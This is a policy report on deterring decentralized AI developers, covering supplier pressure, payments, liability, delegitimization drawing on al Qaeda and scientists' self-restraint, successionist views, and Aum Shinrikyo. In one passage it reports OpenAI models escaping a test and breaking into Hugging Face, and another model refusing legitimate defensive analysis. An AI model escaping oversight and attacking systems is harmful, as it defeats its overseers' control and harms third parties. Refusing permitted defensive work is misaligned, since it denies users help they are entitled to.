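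A developer who lost access to Hugging Face could move to Alibaba's ModelScope hub or share the model file over BitTorrent. As the LLaMA leak showed, removing a model works best before others have copied it.

### Payment services

Card companies can cut off a website without going to court. Under threat of losing card payments, Civitai, a site that hosts AI models, banned models that imitate real people in May 2025. Its processor withdrew that month anyway because Civitai still allowed explicit AI images, many of them legal. The site turned to cryptocurrency, and with its card service already gone, it had less reason to make further concessions.

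Governments can press the issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep the value of a dollar, to freeze them. An American law signed in July 2025, which takes effect by January 2027 at the latest, will require issuers to be technically able to obey lawful orders to freeze tokens. In March 2025 Tether, the largest issuer, froze about $28 million held by Garantex, the exchange Zservers had used, and Garantex suspended its services. People linked to Garantex then opened a new exchange, Grinex, which the United States sanctioned in August. Bitcoin has no issuer, so a developer willing to accept its price swings can avoid this kind of freeze.

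### Investors and token exchanges

Investors in a project without a legal owner may be more exposed to liability than they realize. Lido is a cryptocurrency service whose token holders vote on how to run it. In November 2024 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a lawsuit against three venture capital firms that had bought Lido's tokens. He found that Lido could count as a general partnership and that the firms could be partners in it. Partners generally have to pay the business's debts with their own money. The ruling did not settle whether the firms were liable, but it gives funds good reason to consult lawyers before buying an AI collective's tokens.

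Other rules for investors barely affect collectives. Since January 2025, the US has barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 20 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

Projects such as Bittensor, which pay contributors in their own token, need exchanges where people can sell it. Exchanges that serve Americans must register with the Treasury and check their customers. Binance, the largest, admitted in November 2023 that it had broken these rules and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Six days later it announced that it would stop trading TORN, Tornado Cash's token, whose price fell by more than half. The guilty plea probably influenced this decision, though Binance called it part of a routine review and dropped three other tokens at the same time. A similar fall in the price of Bittensor's token, TAO, would cut the pay of everyone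 training a model on Bittensor, including people no government could identify.

### What a supplier has to know

Suppliers are easiest to punish when they knew whom they were serving. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man whom an Islamic State gunman killed in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding the group by letting it post and recommending its videos. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated Islamic State like any other user and had not consciously taken part in the attack. A hub that hosts thousands of models could make the same defense if a terrorist used one of them. The defense would be weaker if the hub had ignored a police warning about that model.

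Governments can penalize suppliers even when they don't know whom they are serving. They can require companies to ask questions, as the November export rule does, so that a company that fails to ask is already at fault. They can also put a project on a sanctions list, since American sanctions law allows civil penalties even for companies that break the rules by accident. But those powers depend on a foreign interest, so they would be hard to use against an American collective.

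Stricter liability leads suppliers to drop more lawful customers. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is a sanctioned developer whom the supplier can't tell apart from the rest, and serving that developer would bring a $5 million fine. The expected fine is $500 per customer. If each customer brings in only $100, the supplier does best to drop all 10,000.

Banks have cut off lawful customers to reduce their own risk. In 2013 Barclays told about 250 money-transfer firms that it would close their accounts, partly for fear of laundering and terrorist financing. One was Dahabshiil, which many Somalis relied on for money from relatives abroad. Software companies have also cut off lawful users. In 2019 GitHub restricted the accounts of developers in Iran to comply with American sanctions, and restored full service only in 2021, after the Treasury gave it a license. A hub or cloud company facing heavy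 penalties over AI might similarly drop students and small research groups, who would lose much more than a determined criminal with other suppliers.

### How many suppliers have to refuse

The number depends on what the developer needs. To host a file, he needs only one willing company. If n companies could do it and each refuses with probability c, the chance that at least one agrees is

1 − cⁿ

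If 50 companies each refuse a developer 95 percent of the time, he has a 92 percent chance of finding a host. With only three companies, his chance is 14 percent. To push it below 5 percent with 50 companies, the US government would need each of them to refuse at least 99.9 percent of the time. These figures assume that companies decide independently, but in practice one foreign hub that ignores the US government can defeat the whole effort.

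A developer who needs a lot of computing power can't get it from one small company that ignores the threat. A training run like Covenant-72B needs about 160 powerful chips at once. If the companies that refuse the developer own 90 percent of the chips for rent, the developer must compete for the remaining tenth with every other customer those companies turned away. Each refusal therefore raises the price the developer pays, even before the last company agrees to refuse. Threats are most effective against the supply of new chips, because a handful of firms design nearly all of them, but threatening those firms doesn't affect the chips already in private hands.

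Pressure on suppliers can make training a large model slow and expensive, but it probably can't stop a group from storing and running a model it already has.

### How much of the nonproliferation plan is law

Much of Hendrycks and colleagues' plan for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists depends on suppliers. They would have sellers of advanced chips name each buyer and notify the government of every resale. AI companies would verify the identity of customers who want access to hazardous abilities, such as help with virus research. The plan would also presume a developer partly responsible if someone misused its model to cause great harm. Some of these measures overlap with the chip registry that Rahman recommends.

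| Proposal | American law in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| License and record every advanced chip sale | Partly: the need for a license depends on the destination and, since November, on who uses the data center |
| Make chips report their location | Chip Security Act, still part of an unpassed defense package |
| Make chips seek regular permission to run | None |
| Keep the weights of the most advanced models from rogue actors | No export control: Commerce rescinded the only one in November |
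| Agree with other countries not to release models with expert virologists' skills | No agreement |
| Check the identity of users who want hazardous abilities | No general duty |
| Have the government test developers' safeguards | No federal requirement |
| Presume developers partly liable for catastrophic misuse | No federal law |

The control on weights was part of a January 2025 Biden administration rule that the government never enforced (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The control did not cover published weights, so it would not have affected models that anyone can download. Separately, a House draft on model safety would set federal minimum safeguards (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026).

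Existing laws deal mainly with chips and China, while diffuse developers depend more on published models, which American law barely restricts. The proposed agreement not to release models with expert virologists' skills would affect these developers more than any other proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues favor it because nobody can recall model weights once they are public. It would bind the few companies whose models diffuse groups download, which have much more to lose than the groups do.

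## Can loss of legitimacy restrain diffuse AI developers?

A company that publishes AI models can lose money and licenses, but a government can take little from a volunteer who adapts those models at home. That volunteer may still care a great deal about what other developers think of him. Deterrence by delegitimization relies on that concern and needs no penalty. Most of the theory and evidence about it comes from research on al Qaeda.

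### Why militants need approval

Sin traces the idea to the political scientist Alex Wilner, who in 2011 added it to punishment and denial as a third way to deter terrorists.

Militants usually claim to act on principle, and that principle has to excuse acts their own community forbids. Islam prohibits suicide, for example, so al Qaeda needed clerics who would call a suicide bomber a martyr. A recruit who stops believing those clerics expects damnation instead of paradise. His family may be ashamed of him, and neighbors who used to donate or keep quiet may call the police. These changes lower V and raise K in the first section's rule.

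Long and Wilner (2014), in *Delegitimizing al-Qaida*, argue that al Qaeda recruits through one large story about the world, and that the United States and its allies can challenge the ideology behind that story. American officials are badly placed to make the challenge themselves, because recruits expect the group's enemies to condemn it. Recruits will find it harder to dismiss a cleric who once defended the group. Kamolnick (2012), in *Delegitimizing Al-Qaeda*, therefore proposes a "jihad-realist" case, which accepts that armed jihad can be lawful and argues that al Qaeda's terrorism breaks its rules.

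Some groups already restrain themselves. Ismail Abu Shanab, a Hamas leader, said that using poison was contrary to Islamic teaching, although Hamas had no objection to bombing civilians. In 2003 Ayman al-Zawahiri, al Qaeda's deputy leader, called off a cyanide attack in New York, reportedly because he thought it would not be impressive enough. This looks more like concern for prestige than a moral scruple, but prestige depends on other people's approval, so critics can still threaten it.

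### How al Qaeda responded to its critics

In a 2005 letter, Zawahiri warned Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al Qaeda in Iraq, that his killings of Shia civilians and his filmed beheadings were alienating ordinary Muslims. That November Zarqawi's men bombed three hotels in Amman, killing about 60 people, most of them Muslims. Residents of his hometown in Jordan called for his death. The Pew Research Center found that 61 percent of Jordanians had some confidence in Osama bin Laden in the spring of 2005, but only 24 percent did a year later. Public disapproval worried al Qaeda's leaders, but they could not control a commander who had his own money and recruits.

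Sayyid Imam al-Sharif, known as Dr. Fadl, was an even more awkward critic. He had led Egyptian Islamic Jihad, and al Qaeda had used his books to justify its violence. In 2007 he published a series of articles in which he forbade killing non-Muslims in Muslim countries and attacking Muslims whom militants had declared apostates. Zawahiri wrote a book in reply. Also in 2007, the Saudi cleric Salman al-Awdah denounced bin Laden on television and said he was really addressing bin Laden's followers. By 2008 al Qaeda was spending about half its airtime defending its legitimacy.

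Brahimi (2010), in *Crushed in the Shadows*, saw reason to believe that the killing of Muslims in al Qaeda's name had disturbed bin Laden. Papers that American troops took from his house after killing him in 2011 support this. In private letters he had urged affiliates to avoid Muslim casualties, and he had considered renaming al Qaeda.

This shows that al Qaeda's leaders worried about legitimacy, but not that the worry weakened the group. Gerges argues in *Al Qaeda End of the Road* that the decline began right after September 11, when al Qaeda lost its base in Afghanistan and police in many countries rounded up its members. That was about six years before Dr. Fadl's articles. Fadl also wrote the articles in an Egyptian prison, so Zawahiri could suggest that Fadl's jailers were behind them. A militant group can also respond to criticism without becoming peaceful. Al Qaeda's Syrian branch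 later courted local people and gained power partly by doing so.

The Islamic State, which grew out of Zarqawi's organization, is the clearest case against the theory. *Go Local* (2015), published in The American Interest, describes how the group flaunted its atrocities on YouTube. More than 120 Muslim scholars signed a letter rejecting its religious claims in September 2014, yet tens of thousands of foreigners joined it. These recruits were a tiny minority of the world's Muslims, but they were all the group needed. Condemnation works when it comes from people whose approval the actor needs.

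### Scientists who held back

Scientists have sometimes restrained one another without police or soldiers. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because an altered bacterium might spread disease. As far as anyone knows, no laboratory broke the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments judged more dangerous.

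Berg's group had unusual advantages, because it included inventors of the technique and few laboratories could use it. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) also added a penalty for breaking the norm by making safety rules a condition of its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with genetically altered cells without his university's permission. NIH took away some of his funding, and he resigned as head of his department.

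The norm against starting pregnancies with edited human embryos has failed at least once. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit said that doing so would be irresponsible until researchers had shown it was safe and society broadly agreed to it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had hired an American publicist and recorded videos for YouTube, so he evidently expected admiration. Several American scientists had known of his plans. At least one tried to talk him out of it, but none warned the public.

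After He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, more than 100 Chinese scientists quickly condemned him, his university fired him, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. The geneticist Denis Rebrikov announced similar plans in 2019, but Russia's health ministry called them premature, and he has not reported a pregnancy. Other scientists had good reason to be deterred after 2018, though nobody can separate the effect of disgrace from that of prison. The prospect of disgrace failed to deter He Jiankui himself because, although he cared about his colleagues' approval, he misjudged how they would react, and those who could have corrected him kept quiet.

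Biologists have tried to act much earlier on mirror life. Many molecules in living things are either left-handed or right-handed, and a mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems might not recognize it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make such a bacterium unless strong evidence showed it was safe. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been trying to build a mirror cell and gave up the project. The signers thought success was at least a decade away, so few people had to give up much, and the norm against making one has not yet had a real test.

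A norm against publishing a dangerous AI model would be harder to keep, because a single release can make the model available to everyone. Suppose 100 developers could publish such a model, and each independently has a 99 percent chance of respecting the norm. The chance that all of them respect it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If only five laboratories could publish it, the chance would be about 95 percent. Condemnation should work better against a training run that needs dozens of contributors, because the run may fail if enough of them stay away.

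### What open-source developers condemn

Open-source AI developers have a community and reputations to protect. Most work under a stable name, track downloads and hope their models will impress employers or other developers. They have also sometimes accepted limits.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the largest version because it feared misuse. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built a copy and said he would publish it. After talking with OpenAI staff and others, he decided not to, because he didn't want to undermine a norm of caution that might matter more for later models. His copy was weaker than the original, so he gave up less by withholding it than it seemed. In August two graduate students at Brown University published their own version, and OpenAI released its largest version in November. Still, Leahy's case shows that argument alone can dissuade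 an independent developer whom nobody could have punished.

A loose group can also set rules for itself. More than 1,000 researchers joined BigScience, a project that released the language model BLOOM in 2022 under a license that forbids certain harmful uses. The license shows users what the group disapproves of, but nobody can monitor people who run the model at home.

GPT-4chan was a more direct test of condemnation. In 2022, Yannic Kilcher trained the model on posts from a racist forum, then let bots running it post thousands of messages there without telling the forum's users. Several hundred researchers signed a letter, started by two Stanford professors, that condemned him for deploying the bots but not for training a model on hateful text. In response, Kilcher asked his critics to show whom he had harmed. Some months later, he helped lead OpenAssistant, an open chatbot project to which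 more than 13,000 volunteers contributed. The condemnation may have discouraged imitators, but Kilcher kept the goodwill of the people whose help he needed.

Part of the AI developer community approves of removing models' safeguards. In 2023 the programmer Eric Hartford became well known for publishing "uncensored" models, which he had retrained to stop refusing requests. He argued that a computer should do what its owner wants. Hobbyists have since published thousands of such models, and many users thank them for it.

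For someone who uploads a model, the first section's rule reduces to publishing if V is greater than K, because he is almost sure to succeed and very unlikely to be punished. Suppose V is made up of 2 from personal satisfaction, 5 from the approval of hobbyists and 3 from the approval of academic researchers, and K, the burden of uploading, is 1. V − K is then 9. If the researchers condemn him instead, their 3 becomes −3 and V − K is 3, so he still publishes. If the hobbyists condemn him and the researchers approve, V − K is 2 − 5 + 3 − 1 = −1, and he does not publish.

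### Two letters and an accord

In July 2026 two groups published letters that took very different approaches to the dangers of AI. One, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It conceded that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that closed models can also fail or be stolen, that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find flaws in models they can inspect.

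Twenty-five companies and organizations signed at first, and more than 270 had signed by August 3, according to Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*. An August list of signatories includes Prime Intellect, Hugging Face, the open research groups EleutherAI and Nous Research, and Open Athena, which announced the Marin run. It doesn't include Pluralis or Covenant AI.

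Four days later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,300 people eventually signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

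The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports them, stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Some signed despite doubts. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

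These employees have standing as insiders only at the large companies. Their criticism could restrain those companies much as Dr. Fadl's criticism embarrassed al Qaeda. They have no such authority over volunteers, whose projects are far too small to lead in automated AI research anyway.

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its four layers of control:

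1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do, including its use in cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor.
4. A committee of independent board members that oversees the rest.

The companies signed the accord voluntarily, and nobody can enforce it in court, although they accepted that parts of it might become law. On December 3 they agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to aim to hold each board committee's first meeting by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

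No decentralized project signed the accord. Pluralis or Prime Intellect could adopt much of it, since they are companies with investors and staff, but a volunteer collective has no board to form a committee and probably no money for an auditor. None of the accord's four layers covers publishing model weights. Critics can therefore use it to judge how a company supervises its models, but not whether a collective should release one.

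### Why criticism from large companies may backfire

Many open-source developers think that publishing is the responsible thing to do and that secrecy has to be justified. On September 12, 2026, Amodei called on the industry to pace AI development and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The programmer Jake Gold replied the same day with *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026), which asks Amodei to back a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Gold thinks publishing weights would be the real sacrifice and would slow the industry down.

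Amodei has a serious reason to disagree. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), he argues that open models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because nobody can revoke or update published weights. But his company sells access to closed models, so developers can easily conclude that he is protecting its income. Truthout makes a related complaint about *Pacing the Frontier*, arguing that a system for pacing AI would let a small circle of companies define the dangers and write the rules.

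The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 made this suspicion worse. OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the site, where most open models are stored. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with Anthropic's model Fable 5, but the model's safeguards could not recognize the work as defensive. Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models* reports that Hugging Face's head of machine learning told CNBC the company then contained the attack with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. One incident doesn't settle whether open models are safer, but it gives developers who already distrust the large companies a strong example to cite.

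Legislation meets the same distrust. Mowshowitz complains in *AI #179 Part 2* that opponents accuse a bill before Congress of "killing open source" even when someone points out that it would in practice place no restrictions on open models. He is a strong critic of open frontier models, so his account of them may be unfair. He acknowledges the opponents' worry, which is reasonable, that a regulator could later lower the thresholds.

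This suggests that criticism from large companies will win over few developers, and that a broad attack on openness will make the moderates among them defend the extremists. It doesn't prove that condemnation makes anyone publish a dangerous model. The large companies also disagree among themselves. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed both the accord and the letter defending open weights, while Anthropic signed only the accord.

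### Who could speak with authority

Kamolnick's approach suggests that a critic could start by accepting that openness is usually good and arguing that one particular release betrays it, which leaves the developer's principles intact. The critic might point out that a model that helps someone make a virus could bring on the sweeping restrictions that open-source developers fear most. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* already concedes that nobody can take back a release, so the critic would not have to argue that point first.

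EleutherAI may have the best credentials for persuading open developers to accept limits. It grew out of an effort by volunteers, including Leahy, to reproduce closed models and publish them. In 2025 its researchers worked with the UK's AI Security Institute to remove text about biological threats from a model's training data. The model still lacked that knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach it, though it could use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Developers can accept this kind of limit more easily than a demand to publish nothing, because they can still release their weights.

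Biologists could speak about the danger they know best, and some have set an example. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research center in California, published the weights of Evo 2, a model of DNA. It had left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. Other researchers later restored part of the missing ability with extra training, so the omission makes misuse harder but doesn't rule it out.

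Hugging Face's staff have a different kind of authority, because their decisions affect what thousands of developers see and download. When they block a model and explain why, they express disapproval and make the model harder to find. Nvidia's purchase of the company may weaken that authority if developers start to see the staff's decisions as Nvidia's.

Governments would do better to stay out of the argument than to manage it secretly. Sin suggests using information operations to damage a violent group's public standing. If a government ran one against lawful programmers and the programmers found out, independent critics would look like paid agents. Officials can still publish evidence that a model gives dangerous help, with enough detail for skeptical developers to check it but not enough to repeat the harm. Respected developers could then judge the evidence and speak privately to a colleague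 who plans to release such a model. He Jiankui's colleagues had the chance to speak to him in this way, but most did not.

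## Can developers who welcome human replacement be deterred?

Critics can restrain developers through argument if both agree on what would be a disaster. But some people in AI think that machines will replace humans and that this might be good. Writers often call them successionists, a label that covers several different views.

### What successionists say

The most eminent of them is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable" and gave four reasons: nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

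This argument predicts succession but doesn't show that it would be good, and Sutton told Patel that some outcomes would be bad. Sutton is open to change partly because he thinks humanity's record is poor, but he wants the change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". Patel accepted all four steps of the argument but was not reassured by the idea that AIs would be humanity's offspring, since Nazis were human too.

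Sutton has sounded more confident elsewhere. *Experience beats knowledge*, in NUS News, reports that he expects superintelligent AI to be an "unalloyed good". In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he argues against fear-based central control of AI and for "decentralized cooperation".

In *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, an episode with Sutton as guest, the podcaster Daniel Faggella asks how people should "define and create a worthy successor". He means a mind so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life, a standard many possible AIs would not meet.

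In *The Artilect War*, the computer scientist Hugo de Garis predicted that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", his word for godlike artificial intellects. He called supporters Cosmists and opponents Terrans. In his essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* he wrote that building artilects "will be a religion" for Cosmists. Terrans fear that artilects might one day exterminate people as pests, a risk Cosmists would accept for the sake of a higher form of intelligence.

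Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Beff Jezos (the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon) and bayeslord wrote in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". A longer extract in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* says that only "parts of e/acc" consider themselves post-humanists. Many others simply expect things to go well. Truthdig's critical essay *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* says that accelerationists think the risk of AI destroying humanity is very low or nonexistent.

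At least three attitudes are involved. Faggella and the Cosmists would accept replacement by a better mind. Much of e/acc expects no catastrophe, and Sutton often talks the same way. A very few people want a catastrophe for its own sake. In May 2025, for example, a man who believed that nobody should be born bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and died in the explosion. None of the writers above calls for anything like that.

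Nobody seems to have measured how common each attitude is among AI developers. Samuel's *Inside the movement of AI successionists* describes a fringe but growing movement. The closest survey is from 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 published AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The question treated both as bad outcomes, so the answers can't show who would welcome either.

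### Warnings that encourage the listener

Developers who want to stay alive have a reason to hold back if a project might kill everyone, including them. Nobody has to carry out this threat of shared catastrophe, but its effect depends on how developers view that outcome.

The first section's opening example gave an actor a result of +2, so he tried. Suppose he also thinks there is a chance m that his project will end human control of the world, and that this would cost him L. The result becomes

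2 − mL

The invented figures below show four developers who hear a warning that doubles their estimate of m.

| Developer | m before | L | Result before | Result after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears replacement | 0.05 | 100 | −3 | −8 |
| Expects no catastrophe | 0.001 | 100 | +1.9 | +1.8 |
| Welcomes any replacement | 0.05 | −100 | +7 | +12 |
| Accepts only a worthy successor, and thinks one in ten would be worthy | 0.05 | 80 | −2 | −6 |

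The warning makes the third developer more eager. The second hardly reacts because his estimate is still tiny, but he fears the same thing as everyone else, so strong evidence could change his mind. The fourth behaves much like an ordinary cautious person. A critic who wants to reach him should argue that this particular system would make a bad successor, for instance because it has no conscious experience, rather than defend humanity's right to rule.

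Someone who thinks that humanity will stop AI unless he acts has a much stronger motive to break the law to bring about succession than someone who thinks, as Sutton does, that it is bound to happen anyway.

### What they can still lose

A person who cares deeply about a goal has a lot to lose if it fails. Alex Wilner made this point about suicide bombers in *Deterring the Undeterrable* (2011). Someone ready to die usually wants his death to achieve something, so he may hold back if he expects to fail.

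Prison matters to a zealot mainly if it comes before he finishes. Suppose he values success at 1,000 and gives himself a 0.5 chance of it, with the same penalty of 20 and cost of 1 as in the first section. If police can arrest him only afterwards, a 10 percent chance of arrest costs him 2 out of an expected 500. If they would arrest him beforehand, he also loses a tenth of his chance of success, which is worth 50. His result is then

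(1 − p) × 500 − 20p − 1

This stays above zero until p, the probability of arrest, reaches 96 percent. A government that could make arrest that likely would already be stopping nearly everyone, so deterring such a person is almost the same as disrupting him. He may also wait if the risk of arrest is high.

These developers' reliance on collaborators is a bigger weakness. Most people who lend computers to a training run presumably want money or open models, so a coordinator who announced that he hoped AI would replace humanity would lose many of them. If he hid his aim, he could recruit only trusted friends for work that revealed it.

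The threat of losing collaborators works best against people who want a new superhuman mind. Volunteer groups are years behind the leading companies, so they have almost no chance of building one first. But someone who just wants to kill people might need only a published model and a few helpers.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-documented group that tried to bring on a catastrophe is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect discussed earlier that collapsed after its leader's arrest. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) interviewed several senior members, some on death row, for *Aum Shinrikyo*, and acknowledge that the members' accounts may be self-serving or mistaken.

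Aum began as a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, taught that killing was wrong and that 30,000 enlightened monks and nuns could prevent the end of the world. By 1988 he was promising to save only his own followers. In 1990 he and 24 others spent about $7 million running for parliament, and Asahara won 1,783 votes. He had said he would take defeat as a divine sign to go ahead with destruction.

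Asahara wanted Aum to survive the catastrophe and end up in power, so its leaders had plenty to lose. When five members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, each had a getaway driver.

Aum Shinrikyo had ample resources. Recruits who took vows gave up all their property, and the United Nations later put the cost of its chemical plant and contents at $30 million. Its scientists included a chemist, a physician, a physicist and Seiichi Endo, who had studied viruses at Kyoto University. Even so, its biological weapons never killed anyone. In 1990 it sprayed what it believed was botulinum toxin around Tokyo dozens of times, and nobody noticed. One member fell into a tank of the liquid and stayed healthy. In 1993 it tried anthrax, but used a harmless vaccine strain.

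Secrecy caused much of the trouble. Asahara gave the work to followers he trusted, regardless of skill, and Endo had no training in bacteria. The group avoided outside suppliers and built its own sprayers, which kept breaking. Nobody independent could tell the leaders what had gone wrong. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concluded from the failure that mass-casualty bioterrorism is harder than many people assumed.

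Failure did discourage Aum from using biological weapons, but the group switched to sarin, which was more dangerous. In June 1994 members released sarin near the homes of judges in Matsumoto because they expected the judges to rule against the group. The judges survived, but eight other people died.

The switch is also relevant to AI. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig explained that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, while growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". Training a large model over the internet still takes that kind of skill, whereas someone adapting a published model can mostly follow instructions. Secrecy would therefore hinder training much more than adaptation.

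### How Aum reacted to the police

Police rarely bothered Aum, but it reacted each time it thought they were close.

| Pressure | What Aum did | Effect on its weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Police arrest three leaders over a land purchase, October 1990 | Dismantled its weapons sites | Biological work stopped until 1992 |
| Police visit after neighbors complain of a smell, 1993 | Moved the work out of Tokyo | A short delay |
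| Newspapers report traces of sarin near its plant, January 1995 | Destroyed its stock and hid equipment | Lost all its finished sarin |
| Police plan a raid for March 22, 1995 | Attacked the subway on March 20 | Used hurriedly made sarin, about half as potent |

The subway attack killed 13 people and sent about 6,000 to hospital. Cult members targeted trains serving the area around police headquarters as officers arrived for work. Danzig and colleagues think Asahara also hoped to fulfil his prophecy and begin seizing power.

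They found no sign that fear of punishment ever reduced Aum's commitment to these weapons, although police pressure repeatedly disrupted the work. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, thinks the group grew bolder because its early crimes went unpunished, and that a firm response to them might have prevented the later ones. The two views are compatible, because Aum never faced a high chance of punishment and its history can't show whether one would have deterred it. The police did little even after finding an Aum badge in the home of Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer whom members had murdered with his wife and baby son in 1989.

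The death penalty may even have helped Asahara. After those murders he gathered the killers, and an aide read them the law under which they could be executed. From then on, none of them could safely leave or confess. This is the assurance problem from the first section. A government that wants such a group to break up has to offer its less guilty members something better than the punishment they already expect.

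Losing collaborators did not restrain Aum much either. In 1989 its leaders had a member strangled because he wanted to leave. They also misled people. Masami Tsuchiya, the chemist who made the sarin, said his superior had told him that Aum might be attacked with gas and needed samples to prepare a defense. A public AI project can't lock up its contributors, so it would probably lose people much sooner.

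### Stopping people who will not be persuaded

Denial and disruption work regardless of what a person believes, so a government can use them against people who might welcome a catastrophe without finding out who is sincere. Better security for a company's unreleased weights stops a Cosmist and a thief alike, and a DNA supplier that screens its orders can refuse someone who wants to make a virus, whatever the motive. But punishment depends on estimates of what each target values, and for people like Asahara those estimates will often be wrong.

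Denial is unlikely to be enough by itself, because it has to work every time. Aum failed for years before it killed anyone with sarin. Persistent groups learn, and a defense that delays them helps mainly if someone uses the delay to find them. Denial also does nothing about a dangerous model that is already public.

Disruption can also trigger the act it is meant to prevent. In *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, an article on the Japanese site Nippon.com, an officer says that Aum attacked because it learned of the raid, and that nobody could have foreseen this. The article questions whether the attacks were unpreventable, and its doubt seems justified. Police had found traces of sarin beside Aum's plant four months earlier, but Japan had no law against making poison gas, so they waited until they could tie a member to a kidnapping.

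A developer who hears that police are coming could likewise upload an unfinished model within hours, so police should secure the weights before they question anyone. Aum's history still supports acting early, because its members would probably have killed far more people with the purer sarin they had destroyed in January. A law that makes the dangerous step illegal would let police act before they have evidence of another crime.

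### Why an opinion is weak evidence of a plot

A watch list of people who say that AI should replace humanity would consist almost entirely of harmless people, even if every developer planning mass murder held that view. Suppose that 5,000 AI developers hold the view and that ten of them are planning mass murder. Only 0.2 percent of the people on the list would then be dangerous. If only five of the ten plotters held the view, the share would fall to 0.1 percent, and the other five would not be on the list.

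In the United States, the First Amendment protects arguing that human extinction would be good, unless the speech is meant to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. Restraint is also practical because people who expect surveillance stop talking openly, and their colleagues lose the chance to argue with them or notice when they start preparing to act.

Japan's treatment of Aum's successors shows that suspicion can outlast the danger. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that the authorities had contained the sect but failed to close it down. Years later the religion scholar Ian Reader told Vice that the remaining groups were small and "not going to do anything", and that security agencies used Aum's image to seek bigger budgets and more control over religious groups. He may underestimate the groups, but the agencies do have an interest in keeping people afraid of them.

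Danzig and colleagues make the best case for the other side. They argue that police and intelligence agencies should pay attention to eccentric groups that look harmless, because an observer who had seen only Aum's wilder projects, such as its search for uranium in Australia, would have dismissed it. That is a good reason to look into odd behavior. But Asahara had been preaching about the end of the world since 1985, as many religious leaders do, and the useful signs came later, from what Aum did. It held people against their will, its critics disappeared, and its front companies bought large amounts of chemicals. For an AI developer, comparable signs might be stolen weights, attempts to buy dangerous biological material, or a model trained specifically to help with an attack.
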